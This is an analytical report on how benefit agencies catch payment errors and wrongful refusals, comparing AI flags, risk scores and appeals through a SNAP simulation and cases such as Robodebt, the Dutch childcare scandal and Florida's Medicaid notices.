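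The agency has 50 hours of reviewer time. In an ordinary check, reviewers spend ten minutes on a case, and they correct half of the errors in the cases they check. Software flags 80 of the 100 visible errors and adds 20 false flags. Checking a flag takes five minutes, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. The 250 to 300 cases with the highest risk scores contain 60% of the errors. As before, an uncorrected payment error costs $600 and a wrongful refusal costs $1,200.

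| What reviewers check | Hours | Payment errors corrected | Wrongful refusals corrected | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every approval | 167 | 80 | 0 | $48,000 |
| Random approvals | 50 | 24 | 0 | $14,400 |
| Approvals with the highest risk scores | 50 | 48 | 0 | $28,800 |
| AI flags only | 8 | 64 | 0 | $38,400 |
| Every refusal | 50 | 0 | 18 | $21,600 |
| AI flags, then the riskiest unflagged approvals | 50 | 88 | 0 | $52,800 |
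| AI flags, then refusals | 50 | 64 | 15 | $56,400 |

Checking every approval takes more than three times the hours available and delays the 840 correct ones. Random checks correct the fewest payment errors, but they are the only way to estimate how many errors the agency is missing, because reviewing only flagged cases doesn't show what the software fails to flag. It makes sense to keep some random checks whatever else the agency does.

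Risk scores miss errors in households that look ordinary, and they are based on past cases. A model trained on cases from before H.R. 1 has no examples of the mistakes that the law's new work rules cause. AI flags also miss all 60 errors that left no trace in the file.

The last two rows are close enough that slightly different inputs would reverse their order, but the options they describe help different people. A state that wants to avoid the planned SNAP charge would spend its remaining hours on approvals, because wrongful refusals don't count towards the charge. If its risk model was trained on quality control records of households that received benefits, the state also couldn't simply apply that model to refusals.

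### The SNAP simulation

Chohlas-Wood compared risk scores, AI flags and a combination of the two using USDA's public quality control records. For each payment error, the records show which part of the case was wrong, such as wages, and why, such as a data entry mistake. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on records from fiscal 2022 and 2023, and simulated reviewers checking fiscal 2024 cases from 48 states and the District of Columbia.

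No language model read any case files. Chohlas-Wood instead sorted the recorded errors by cause. The simulation treats typing mistakes, misapplied policy and faulty arithmetic as errors that AI could detect, and unreported income as one it could not. The three methods then work as follows:

- **AI flags.** Software flags 80% of the detectable errors, and 80% of all flags are correct. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors.
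- **Risk scores.** Reviewers start with the riskiest case and check chosen parts of it, such as earned income or housing costs. Each part takes ten minutes, with a 50% chance of correcting every error in it.
- **Combined.** Reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases. They then make ordinary checks of cases that have no flags. A flagged case gets no further search.

Suppose a mother of two submits pay stubs from her shop job. The caseworker mistypes her wages, which makes her benefit $100 a month too high. She also didn't report a weekend job, which adds another $150 a month to the overpayment.

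Flags alone give a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of correcting the typing mistake and no chance of finding the weekend job. On average, this removes $64 of the $250 error. With risk scores alone, her earned income gets a ten-minute check only if her score is high enough. That check has a 50% chance of correcting both errors, which removes $125 on average.

In the combined method, the software has an 80% chance of flagging the mistyped wage. If it does, the reviewer checks only that flag. If the software misses the mistake, her case can still get an ordinary check. Ignoring false flags, the average correction is $89 (0.8 × 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × $250), and the chance of finding the weekend job is only 10%.

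The combined method does worse than a risk-based check in this case because a correct flag about a small error ends the search for a bigger one. It does better across a whole caseload because there is no error to find in most ordinary checks.

### Results

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) start with a payment error rate of at least 6%. The combined method brings 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores and 19 for flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores bring the rate below 6%, risk scores cost about seven times as much at the median. Review generally costs far less than the lowest charge a state would otherwise face.

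Checking only flagged cases is enough in California but not in Massachusetts. In California, it quickly brings the error rate below 6%, while risk-based review needs about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, the error rate is still too high after reviewers have found all the detectable errors.

Risk-based review would cost more than the combined method even with better risk scores. In one test, the scores identified exactly which cases contained an error big enough to count, but risk-based review still cost three times as much because reviewers had to search each case to find out what was wrong.

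Chohlas-Wood also varied the other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Flags alone | Risk scores | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of real flagged errors | 17 | 25 | 24 |
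| Ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 27 | 27 |

(The numbers are jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27.)

Giving the software more information helps much more than making it better at reading the file. Perfect detection of visible errors adds two jurisdictions to the total for flags alone, while access to unreported information adds eight. Agencies already have some of that information. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2026) lists a daily match between benefit recipients and employers' reports of new hires, as well as matches with federal tax records. A new-hire match could reveal the mother's weekend job if her employer reported it, but not if she was paid in cash. Someone would need to check that match, as with any other.

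### How much the assumptions matter

The simulation probably overestimates how long ordinary checks take. In the state programme mentioned earlier, caseworkers checked earned and unearned income in under five minutes, while the simulation assumes 20 minutes for the same work. Halving the time for an ordinary check halves the cost ratio, from about 7 to 3.5. If that pattern continued, the ratio would fall below two at the state's speed, and the cost of building an AI tool, which the simulation leaves out, could then matter. The same state projected that three simple selection rules would cut its payment error rate by about a quarter, so an agency can get a good deal of the benefit without a language model.

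On the other hand, a 50% chance of finding an unreported job in ten minutes seems too high. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, notes that quality control auditors spend far longer on each case than frontline staff and often use data that those staff don't have. A reviewer reading the same file as the caseworker wouldn't find everything the auditors found.

The most important untested assumption is that 80% of flags are correct. Chohlas-Wood varied how many errors the software catches but not the share of its flags that are false. On the simulation's other assumptions, reviewers spend about eight minutes for each error they correct. If only 20% of flags were correct, they would spend 31 minutes. Ordinary checks would still take longer if only one case in ten contained an error. Ten checks take 100 minutes and have a 50% chance of correcting that error, so each correction would take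 200 minutes on average. Inaccurate flags could therefore save staff time while causing claimants a lot of unnecessary trouble.

The public records also leave out households found to be ineligible, although payments to them count in the official error rate, so the simulated rates are generally a few percentage points too low. If a state's error rate is 10% officially but 7% in these records, review has to remove just over one point of error in the simulation but more than four in reality. The evidence that review would lower error enough in nearly every state is therefore much weaker than the evidence that flags make review cheaper.

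The simulation also doesn't measure delay, requests for documents or wrongful denials. Chohlas-Wood recommends testing the flags against human assessments of real files, then running pilots that track all three.

### Likely errors or large ones

An agency that uses risk scores also has to decide whether to rank cases by the likelihood of an error or by the expected dollars in error. Michigan's chief operating officer for health and human services, David Knezek, told state senators that one- and two-person households have the most errors but larger households have the largest ones, States Newsroom reported. If a single person has a 20% chance of a $100 error and a family of five has a 12% chance of a $250 error, the single person ranks first by likelihood, but the family ranks first by expected dollars, with $30 compared with $20. Ranking by expected dollars would therefore make more families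 with children wait for a second check.

The federal cut-off also affects the choice of cases. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?*, a guide from a nonprofit that helps governments with technology, advises states to concentrate on errors large enough to count in the official rate, rather than on errors such as a missed cost-of-living increase in another benefit, which might change a SNAP payment by only $10 to $20. This is sensible advice for reducing the rate, but an underpayment of $50 a month is also below the cut-off, and it costs a household $600 a year.

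### What Michigan has reported

Some states have adopted tools that flag high-risk cases without waiting for the pilots that Chohlas-Wood recommends. In a survey described in APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*, 16 of 39 states said they already use such tools, and another 15 were considering them.

The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors before the state approves a case. Blake reports that it carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or about $8.60 per review. Michigan Public quotes Knezek's testimony differently, attributing the $150,000 to about 1,500 case reads, or about $100 each.

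Both figures could be right if the tool found errors in 1,500 of the 17,500 cases, but that would be a weak result. Michigan's possible charge of $304 million is 10% of its benefits, so the state issues about $3 billion a year, or about $180 a month for each of the 1.4 million recipients that the ACLU of Michigan mentions. At the state's 2024 error rate, 17,500 typical cases would contain about $300,000 of errors a month, even if every case were a single person. That is twice what MiCARA found. If the state had tallied only 1,500 cases and the $150,000 came from those, the tool found several times more than a random selection would. Michigan could settle this by publishing its counts.

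Officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly, so it is unclear how many of the potential errors were real. The $150,000 also isn't split into overpayments and underpayments.

Under either reading, the amount is small compared with the reduction in errors the state needs. Michigan's payment error rate rose to 9.89% in fiscal 2025 (McClallen, 2026, *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*). Getting below 6% means removing nearly $120 million of errors a year. At the pace Knezek described, MiCARA would remove $3.6 million, or 3% of that, if each error would otherwise have lasted six months. The state may have expanded its use of MiCARA since March, and it is also spending money on other ways to reduce errors.

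Knezek also told the senators that the tool can target the cases "most likely for fraud". A wage that doesn't match a pay stub is evidence of an error, but it doesn't show that anyone lied. Michele Gilman pointed out to States Newsroom that fraud is rare, which makes false accusations common. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 claimants commit fraud, and a tool catches nine of them but flags 5% of the honest ones. About 50 of its 59 flags would be false.

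### Nevada, West Virginia and Florida

Each month, Nevada uses software from SAS to score the state's SNAP decisions by the likelihood and size of a possible error, and staff investigate the highest-scoring cases. Nevada has spent about $1 million on the system, according to Blake.

The main result comes from a press release by the vendor, SAS, which says caseworkers had identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments after two months. The Nevada Independent reports that the state's error rate was about 6.5% in fiscal 2025 and that a 5% charge would cost the state about $50 million a year. That implies about $83 million a month in benefits, of which $130,000 is about 0.16%. If the SAS figure is right, all of it counted in the official rate, and staff corrected it in time, it would provide about a third of the half-point reduction Nevada needs, which is a useful amount.

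SAS also says the system will help families get the full amount they qualify for, but gives no figure for underpayments. If Nevada's errors followed the national pattern for fiscal 2024, a search that found $130,000 in overpayments would also find about $23,000 in underpayments. Either caseworkers found some and SAS didn't mention them, or the search is better at finding overpayments. Nevada says the system hasn't caused any wrongful denials or delays, a claim that an independent audit could check.

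If Nevada's error rate falls, it will be hard to tell how much the system contributed, because the state is also demanding proof of rent and utility costs and reviewing eligibility twice a year instead of once. Those changes could lower the rate partly by causing eligible households to lose benefits.

West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same SAS technology but has not yet put it fully into operation. Florida's $4 million plan has no results to assess either. In August, Representative Maxwell Frost and six other members of Congress from Florida wrote that they were concerned about relying on a "relatively unproven technology".

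### Stopping an error before anyone has to find it

North Carolina found a recurring error that it could prevent without reviewing more cases. When a claimant's rent changed, the eligibility system added the new rent without ending the old one, so deductions accumulated. Route Fifty's *Inside North Carolina’s efforts to reduce SNAP payment error rates* (2026) reports that the system now alerts caseworkers to the extra deduction and lets them close the old one with a single click. Caseworkers have used that option more than 20,000 times.

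Reviewing those deductions later, at five minutes each, would have taken nearly 1,700 hours. The alert also reaches the person who already has the case open and knows whether the claimant really has two housing costs. When reviewers keep finding the same mistake, changing the data entry screen is probably better than getting faster at finding it. But this only works for errors that a simple rule can recognise, and caseworkers may start clicking through alerts without reading them if they see too many.

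### Insight and disability decisions

The Social Security Administration has used flags in a different kind of case for years. Its Insight software analyses the text of disability decisions along with other case data. The Social Security Administration (2024) says the software alerts staff in real time to possible faults, so they can fix them before the case goes to another employee or to the claimant. Staff in the agency's appeals office developed the tool to find errors in judges' decisions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software* (2019). Analysts there use it when they recommend whether to uphold, change, reverse or send back a decision.

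Insight can therefore help with refusals, which SNAP's payment checks leave out. But a clear and complete written decision can still be wrong, for instance if the file lacks a medical record that would have changed the result. The court returns cases to the veterans' board mainly because of inadequate explanations, so a tool that caught these could greatly reduce the number of returned cases without changing who gets benefits.

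Fewer returned decisions would therefore be an incomplete measure of Insight's success. A randomised trial should count wrong outcomes separately from badly explained ones, and measure how long claimants waited.

### Approve automatically, review every refusal

A simple rule would let software approve claims but require a person to check every refusal. It would have stopped MiDAS from accusing people overnight, and it assigns staff to the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. In the invented agency, staff who spent ten minutes checking each of the 300 refusals would correct 18 of the 36 wrongful ones.

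The rule would leave all 160 payment errors uncorrected, including overpayments that some households would later have to repay. If the agency automatically approved only cases without a flag, it could correct 64 of the errors with about eight more hours of review.

A review of refusals would not protect underpaid claimants, because the software approved their claims. Michigan's underpayment rate was 1.5% in fiscal 2024, according to WHMI's *Rep. Woolford Calls Out "Waste, Fraud and Abuse" Within MDHHS*. On $3 billion in benefits, that is about $46 million a year. One remedy is to have a person check an approval whenever the software uses a higher income or lower expenses than the claimant reported. Software can easily make that comparison.

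Incomplete applications are harder to review. Rahman (2026), in *167K Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer*, reports that new work requirements and paperwork are making it harder for people in Michigan to keep their benefits. Some of the 167,000 who left presumably no longer qualified. To help the others, a reviewer would have to do more than confirm that a document is missing. They could, for example, look for the information elsewhere and try to contact the claimant. Someone who never sends in a renewal form may also lose benefits when the approval period ends, and in that case there is no refusal to review.

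The decision to ask for more documents can matter as much as the refusal that follows. In APHSA's survey, 29 of 38 states were relying less on claimants' own statements or considering doing so. Suppose the invented agency writes to every household the software flags, and one in ten of the wrongly flagged households fails to reply and loses its benefits. With 20 false flags, two households would lose their benefits. If only 20% of flags were correct, there would be 320 false flags and 32 households would lose their benefits, nearly as many as the 36 wrongful refusals the agency started with. A reviewer at the end would see only that each household had failed to send the documents. A person should therefore check the flag before the letter goes out.

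Finally, an agency can avoid a refusal, and the review that comes with it, by leaving a difficult application undecided. Fifteen of 38 states told APHSA that they had reduced their focus on paying benefits on time to work on accuracy. If the agency treated every application still undecided after the 30-day deadline like a refusal, a person would have to look at it even if the claimant hadn't complained.

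## Whether appeals put wrong decisions right

An appeal starts only if the claimant asks for one, so relying on appeals costs an agency much less than checking every refusal. It also leaves many errors uncorrected, because many people who are wrongly refused don't appeal, even though they have every reason to. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 200 people, 25% of them appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win. Fifty people appeal and 40 get their benefits, but the other 160 don't, even though the hearings worked well.

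A reviewer who corrects half of all errors, as earlier examples assumed, would correct 100 of the 200 wrong refusals before anyone missed a payment. With the same 80% success rate, appeals could match that only if 62.5% of the people wrongly refused appealed. An agency that used both would correct 120, since 25 of the remaining 100 people would appeal and 20 would win. The figure of 120 is probably optimistic, because errors that a reviewer misses are likely to be harder to prove.

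### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates* defines the reversal rate as the share of cases heard on appeal that ended in favour of whoever appealed. This leaves out everyone who accepted the decision, so it does not measure how often the agency is wrong, although officials and critics both quote the share of appeals that claimants win as if it did.

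Suppose the agency refused 1,000 people, 200 wrongly and 800 rightly. Of the 200 wrongly refused, 50 appeal and 40 win. If 40 of the 800 rightly refused also appeal and lose, 40 of 90 appeals succeed, a reversal rate of 44%. If 200 of the 800 appeal and lose, 40 of 250 appeals succeed, a rate of 16%. In both cases, 20% of the agency's refusals were wrong.

US unemployment insurance is one of the few programmes where appeal results can be compared with an audit of denials. Experian's *How Often Do Employees Win Unemployment Appeals?* cites Labor Department data showing that 28.7% of claimants who appealed overturned their denials in the year to September 2023. For the federal audit, investigators take random samples of denials in every state, interview people again and collect new evidence. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 11% and 13% of denials were improper in 2023,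 depending on the type of denial. The success rate on appeal was therefore more than twice the rate of improper denials, which makes sense if people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

Some reversals also rest on new evidence, as they did in *Mathews*, and a tribunal can be wrong too.

### Three programmes

| Programme | Stage | Claimants who won | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, Oregon, March 2026 | First appeal | 30% | Not given |
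| Unemployment, California, July to December 2025 | First appeal | 47% of issues | Not given |
| US disability benefits, fiscal 2025 | Reconsideration by the agency | 16% | About 8 months |
| US disability benefits, fiscal 2025 | Hearing before a judge | 50% | About 8½ months |
| UK Personal Independence Payment, April to June 2026 | Tribunal hearing | 67% | 37 weeks (average for all benefits) |

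**Unemployment insurance.** In the State of Oregon (2026) figures, claimants won 444 of the 1,469 appeals they brought, and employers won 65 of 178. The California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board's *Lower Authority Effect on Appellant Interest* (2026) counts issues, and one case can contain several. Claimants won 51% of the issues under the state code's section on false statements.

These appeals can take only weeks. Washington State (2026) had 3,165 first-level appeals pending at the end of April, with an average age of 21.5 days. The full wait is longer because those cases were still open.

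The federal audit also records whether an agency had already corrected a wrong denial, through an appeal or on its own initiative, before the audit of the case ended. Agencies had corrected only 2% of wrong denials about why a job ended, and 10% to 13% of wrong denials of other types. Some appeals were presumably still to come, so these figures understate the final number. But in about half of the wrong denials about why a job ended, the error was visible in the file, because the agency had identified the issue and then handled it incorrectly.

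Winning doesn't guarantee payment either. A worker who appeals has to keep filing a claim for every week out of work, even though the agency has said they don't qualify. O'Rourke points out that someone who doesn't know this can win and still get nothing for the weeks they didn't claim. In Georgia, the state couldn't pay more than a quarter of the wrong denials that auditors checked, probably because of rules that make decisions final after a time.

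**US disability benefits.** In most cases a refused applicant must first ask Social Security to reconsider, and can go to a judge only if that fails. In fiscal 2025, according to Social Security workload figures reported by the law firm Nick Ortiz Law, the agency decided about 2.2 million applications and approved 36%, leaving about 1.4 million refusals. It also decided 585,000 reconsiderations and 278,000 hearings. At the success rates in the table, those two stages produced about 232,000 awards, or one for every six refusals. The figures count different people at different stages in the same year, so the ratio is only a rough guide to what happens to one group of applicants.

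Some of the refused applicants who never appealed weren't disabled enough to qualify, and others may have been too ill to continue, but the figures don't show how many were in each group.

Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* reports that the average wait for a disability hearing has fallen to 265 days, the lowest in two decades. AARP's *How long will I wait for a Social Security disability hearing?* gives about eight and a half months for cases that judges decided in December 2025. Reconsideration adds an average of eight months before that, according to supporters of a bill that Empire Justice Center describes. An applicant who wins before a judge may therefore have waited well over a year since the first refusal.

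The bill, introduced in April 2026, would make reconsideration optional. The case for this is good, since 84% of people get nothing from that stage except a delay. But if all 585,000 went straight to a judge, judges' caseloads would more than double, and the wait for a hearing could grow by more than the eight months saved.

**UK disability benefits.** Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a disability. Claimants must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the tribunal changed DWP's decision in the claimant's favour in 67% of the PIP cases it decided at a hearing between April and June.

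*Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* shows that tribunal hearings overturned 3% of initial PIP decisions. Critics of the department tend to prefer the 67% overturn rate at hearings, while its defenders tend to prefer the 3%. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how often the department is wrong. The 67% covers only people who got as far as a hearing. The 3% covers all initial decisions, including awards that satisfied the claimant, and misses wrong decisions that nobody took to a hearing.

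Only 34% of people who completed a reconsideration of an initial decision went on to appeal. The department changed its decision before the hearing in 19% of those appeals, and in 45% of appeals over a later review of an existing award. Because it conceded nearly half of the award review appeals without a hearing, it could probably have noticed the problems in those cases at reconsideration.

The British queue is growing quickly. The tribunal received 46,000 benefit appeals in the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier, and cleared 31,000. At the end of June 129,000 were open, though a data problem may have inflated that count by about 5,000. At that rate, the tribunal would need just over a year to clear them, even if nobody else appealed.

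### Cuts that nobody could explain

People have little reason to appeal a decision they think might be right, and they can't prepare a case if they don't know what the agency got wrong. This is a particular problem when software makes the calculation.

In 2016 Arkansas's home-care algorithm replaced nurses in setting people's hours of care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could only tell her the computer's result. Lawyers who examined the system during a lawsuit found that it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and failed to account properly for diabetes. A claimant could not have discovered either fault by describing her needs at a hearing. In 2018 a state court stopped Arkansas from using the algorithm because the state hadn't given the public proper notice before adopting it.

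Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When people asked why their budgets had fallen, the state said the formula was a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court made the state disclose it. Idaho had built the formula from a small set of records after discarding most of its data as unreliable. The judge ruled in 2016 that the arrangement violated due process.

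The software in both states was faulty, but ordinary policy choices made the faults hard to challenge. Officials could have tested the calculation before cutting anyone's care and explained it in each letter. Legal action eventually helped, but only after lawyers had spent years on cases that few claimants could have brought alone.

### The Florida Medicaid notices

A Florida case shows that unclear notices can defeat an appeal even when no secret formula is involved. The case concerned letters telling families that they earned too much for Medicaid. After a six-day trial, a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the letters "border on the incomprehensible". *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026) describes the ruling for the National Health Law Program, which helped bring the case.

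Florida's Medicaid letters used the same heading, "Medicaid", for different kinds of coverage, so a family could read that the state had both approved and refused Medicaid on the same date. The letters didn't give the household size or income that the state had used. Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026) reports that one mother's denial was on page 8 of a 12-page letter.

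Florida argued that people could find out more by phone or online. But the online accounts held no more information than the letters, and in April 2024 only about 32% of callers who asked for a live agent reached one. Agents also gave some callers wrong information. One told Kimber Taylor, who had recently given birth, that she earned too much to qualify, although the law protected her coverage and her baby's regardless of her income. She believed the agent and ran up medical bills.

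Another mother, Jennifer V., had seven children and learned from a medical provider that her one-year-old would lose coverage. She waited on hold for over an hour without reaching anyone. She didn't understand until she found a lawyer that the state may not have counted everyone in her household. The income limit rises with household size, so leaving people out can make a family's income appear too high to qualify. If the letter had listed a household size, she could have spotted the mistake quickly.

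The state later ended the same child's coverage again because of the same error. Putting one case right hadn't changed whatever caused it.

Florida's lawyers replied that the trial covered four cases out of four million. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the judge had also heard how the state made its decisions and found a significant risk of error throughout. The families who could have supplied better statistics couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

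According to Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026), the judge barred the state from ending coverage over income for the affected groups until its letters explained whose coverage was ending, the household size, the income counted, the category of coverage, and the income limit. The state also had to send new letters to people who had already lost coverage, and they could have Medicaid while they appealed.

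The appeals court refused Florida's request to suspend the order. Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026) says the state then had until May 1 to send the corrected letters or restore coverage. The state had said it couldn't fix the letters, but under the order it did so in months, according to Venkatasubban's July report, *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026). On November 4 the appeals court upheld the ruling and left the order in force. Even state employees sometimes couldn't tell from the letters whose coverage was ending, according to Venkatasubban's *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (2026).

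### Robodebt: when the agency loses and carries on

Claimants won some tribunal hearings on the right legal point against Australia's Robodebt scheme. The scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, continued for more than two years afterwards.

The government pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office held figures for income over a whole year or period of employment. Robodebt's software compared those figures with what people had reported while on benefits. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the software spread the income evenly over the period.

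In this simplified example, a claimant is out of work for 13 fortnights and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight | While unemployed | While working |
|---|---|---|
| Income the person earned | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$0 |
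| Benefit due under averaging | A$100 | Not claimed |

The person told the truth and received the right amount, and every number from the tax office is correct. The software still calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights the person was unemployed, and issues a bill for A$5,850. Michigan's MiDAS system made nearly the same mistake with quarterly wages.

People could avoid the debt by producing payslips, often from years earlier and from employers that no longer existed. Staff had generally obtained records from employers when a discrepancy needed checking, but the new scheme put that work on the person accused.

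In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged income didn't prove a debt. He decided several other cases the same way. But rulings at his level of the tribunal were private and applied only to the case being decided. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where decisions were public. Instead it accepted the individual losses and kept sending out the debts. Carney's term ended later that year, and the government did not reappoint him.

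People who challenged averaged debts were getting them cancelled, so someone inside the department could reasonably have thought that appeals were working. But even after a ruling that its method was unlawful, the department kept using it on everyone else.

In November 2019, the government conceded a test case that Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court. The court approved a class action settlement in 2021. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation.

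A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. Evidence from the commission helped the class action's lawyers reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

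Software let the department raise more debts than staff could have managed, but it carried out the calculation correctly. The law supported the claimants throughout, because it measured income by the fortnight. The main failure was in policy, as ministers wanted savings and officials kept using an unlawful method after their own lawyers and the tribunal had rejected it. Human involvement would not have been enough to prevent the wrong debts either, since staff in the 2015 pilot had raised averaged debts by hand.

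### The Dutch childcare scandal: when the courts agree with the agency

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff got no explanation of why the model had picked a case, so they started from a suspicion and had to find something to support it.

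The model was only one way an investigation could start. The authority also had a fraud team that targeted whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them. Switching off the model would not have helped these parents. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 such families, many of whom had waited far too long for an answer to their objections.

The most damage came after a check. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid all of their share, the authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back. For example, a family might have childcare costs of €13,200, an allowance of €12,000, and proof of paying all but €300 of its own €1,200 share. The authority would demand the full €12,000, although a proportionate correction would be about €270.

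For years, parents who went to court lost. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required full repayment and left no room to consider whether that was fair. Lower courts generally followed it. In October 2019 the Council reversed its position and ruled that the authority could take account of how much parents had paid. The judges had reinterpreted the relevant law, which Parliament hadn't changed in the meantime. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

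*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The state has since promised at least €30,000 to each of the tens of thousands of parents it recognises as victims, many of whom had already lost homes or jobs.

The Dutch case is harder for supporters of appeals than Robodebt. In Robodebt, an Australian department ignored correct tribunal rulings, which a stricter duty to obey them could fix. In the Dutch case, independent judges heard parents' appeals and repeatedly upheld the wrong decisions. An appeal can correct mistakes in applying a rule, but if the court accepts a harsh rule, the appeal just confirms the result. Discriminatory software helped choose whom to investigate. The courts' reading of the law and a political drive against fraud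 turned small gaps in paperwork into debts that families couldn't pay.

### The UK child benefit suspensions: when the money stops first

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, used Home Office travel records to look for parents who had moved abroad. Child benefit normally continues during a trip of up to eight weeks. HMRC suspended payments to about 23,500 families whose records seemed to show they had left and not come back.

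Many of the parents had been on holiday, and the records often included their flight out but not their journey home. In Northern Ireland, for example, a family could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home without creating a UK arrival record. Other parents had booked a flight and never boarded it. HMRC asked both groups to prove that they still lived in the UK, although they had never moved away.

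In an earlier trial, HMRC had compared the travel data with payroll records, which would show that a parent was still working in the UK. HMRC dropped that check when it expanded the scheme. After the Belfast news site The Detail and the Guardian reported the suspensions, HMRC apologised, brought the payroll check back, and said it would give parents a month to reply before stopping their payments.

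The matching software worked roughly as HMRC intended, listing people with a departure and no recorded return. The data weren't enough to conclude that they had emigrated. The eight-week rule was reasonable. HMRC's policy was to suspend payments first and ask afterwards, and it could reverse that policy within weeks.

Formal appeals would have been little use here. Child benefit for an eldest child was £26.05 a week, so at the tribunal's current average of 37 weeks, a family would go without about £960 before a decision. Press coverage and a quick correction by HMRC helped far more, but only because so many families had the same problem at once that it made the news.

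### AI inside the appeal

Long queues also give agencies a reason to use AI on appeals. In 2024 Nevada's employment department signed a contract of about $1.4 million with Google for a system that reads the transcript and documents from an unemployment hearing and drafts a ruling. The department said a human referee would review every draft before a ruling went out, and it expected the system to produce drafts in minutes instead of hours.

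The time saved could matter a great deal. If a hearing takes one hour and writing the ruling takes two, a referee needs three hours per case. If the referee instead spends half an hour checking and correcting a draft, each case takes an hour and a half, and the same referee can decide twice as many. For someone with no income, getting a decision in three weeks instead of six improves the quality of the appeal.

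Errors at this stage are risky because the referee's hearing is the last place where most claimants can dispute the facts. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services said that courts reviewing these rulings generally can't replace the referee's findings of fact with their own. If a draft ruling includes something no witness said and the referee misses it, a judge may have to accept it. The referee, who has just heard the evidence, is better placed to catch such an error than the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment. But a referee with a long queue may read a persuasive draft and forget a doubt that came up at the hearing.

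As suggested earlier for caseworkers, the referee could record the outcome and main reasons before seeing the draft, and each finding of fact could link to the relevant passage in the transcript. Nevada could test the arrangement by having a second referee, who hasn't seen the drafts, decide a random sample of the same hearings using the recordings.

AI can also help claimants challenge decisions. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* notes that AI tools may help patients appeal when a private insurer refuses to pay, and some already write the letters for free. Similarly, a benefit claimant can ask a general chatbot to explain a notice, find the deadline and draft an appeal. Current models are good at this kind of writing, and they could most help people who give up because the form is intimidating.

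In the earlier example, such tools might raise the share of wrongly refused people who appeal from 25% to 50%. Eighty would win instead of 40. But appeals would also become easier for the 800 people whom the agency rightly refused. If the number of them appealing rose from 40 to 200, the tribunal would have 300 cases instead of 90, more than three times the work for twice the corrections. The British tribunal, already clearing only two thirds of the appeals it receives, would not cope with that. (Nothing in its statistics shows whether AI contributed to the recent increase.)

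A chatbot also can't supply information the agency withholds. It could usefully have told Jennifer V. that household size affects the income limit, but not which household size Florida had used.

### When an appeal is enough

An appeal can replace an earlier review if the claimant doesn't lose much by waiting for it. For someone already on a benefit, the simplest way to ensure this is to keep paying until the appeal is decided, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* required for welfare. SNAP does so if the household asks for a hearing in time and its approval period hasn't run out, but a household that loses has to repay the benefits paid in the meantime, so some people with good cases won't take the risk.

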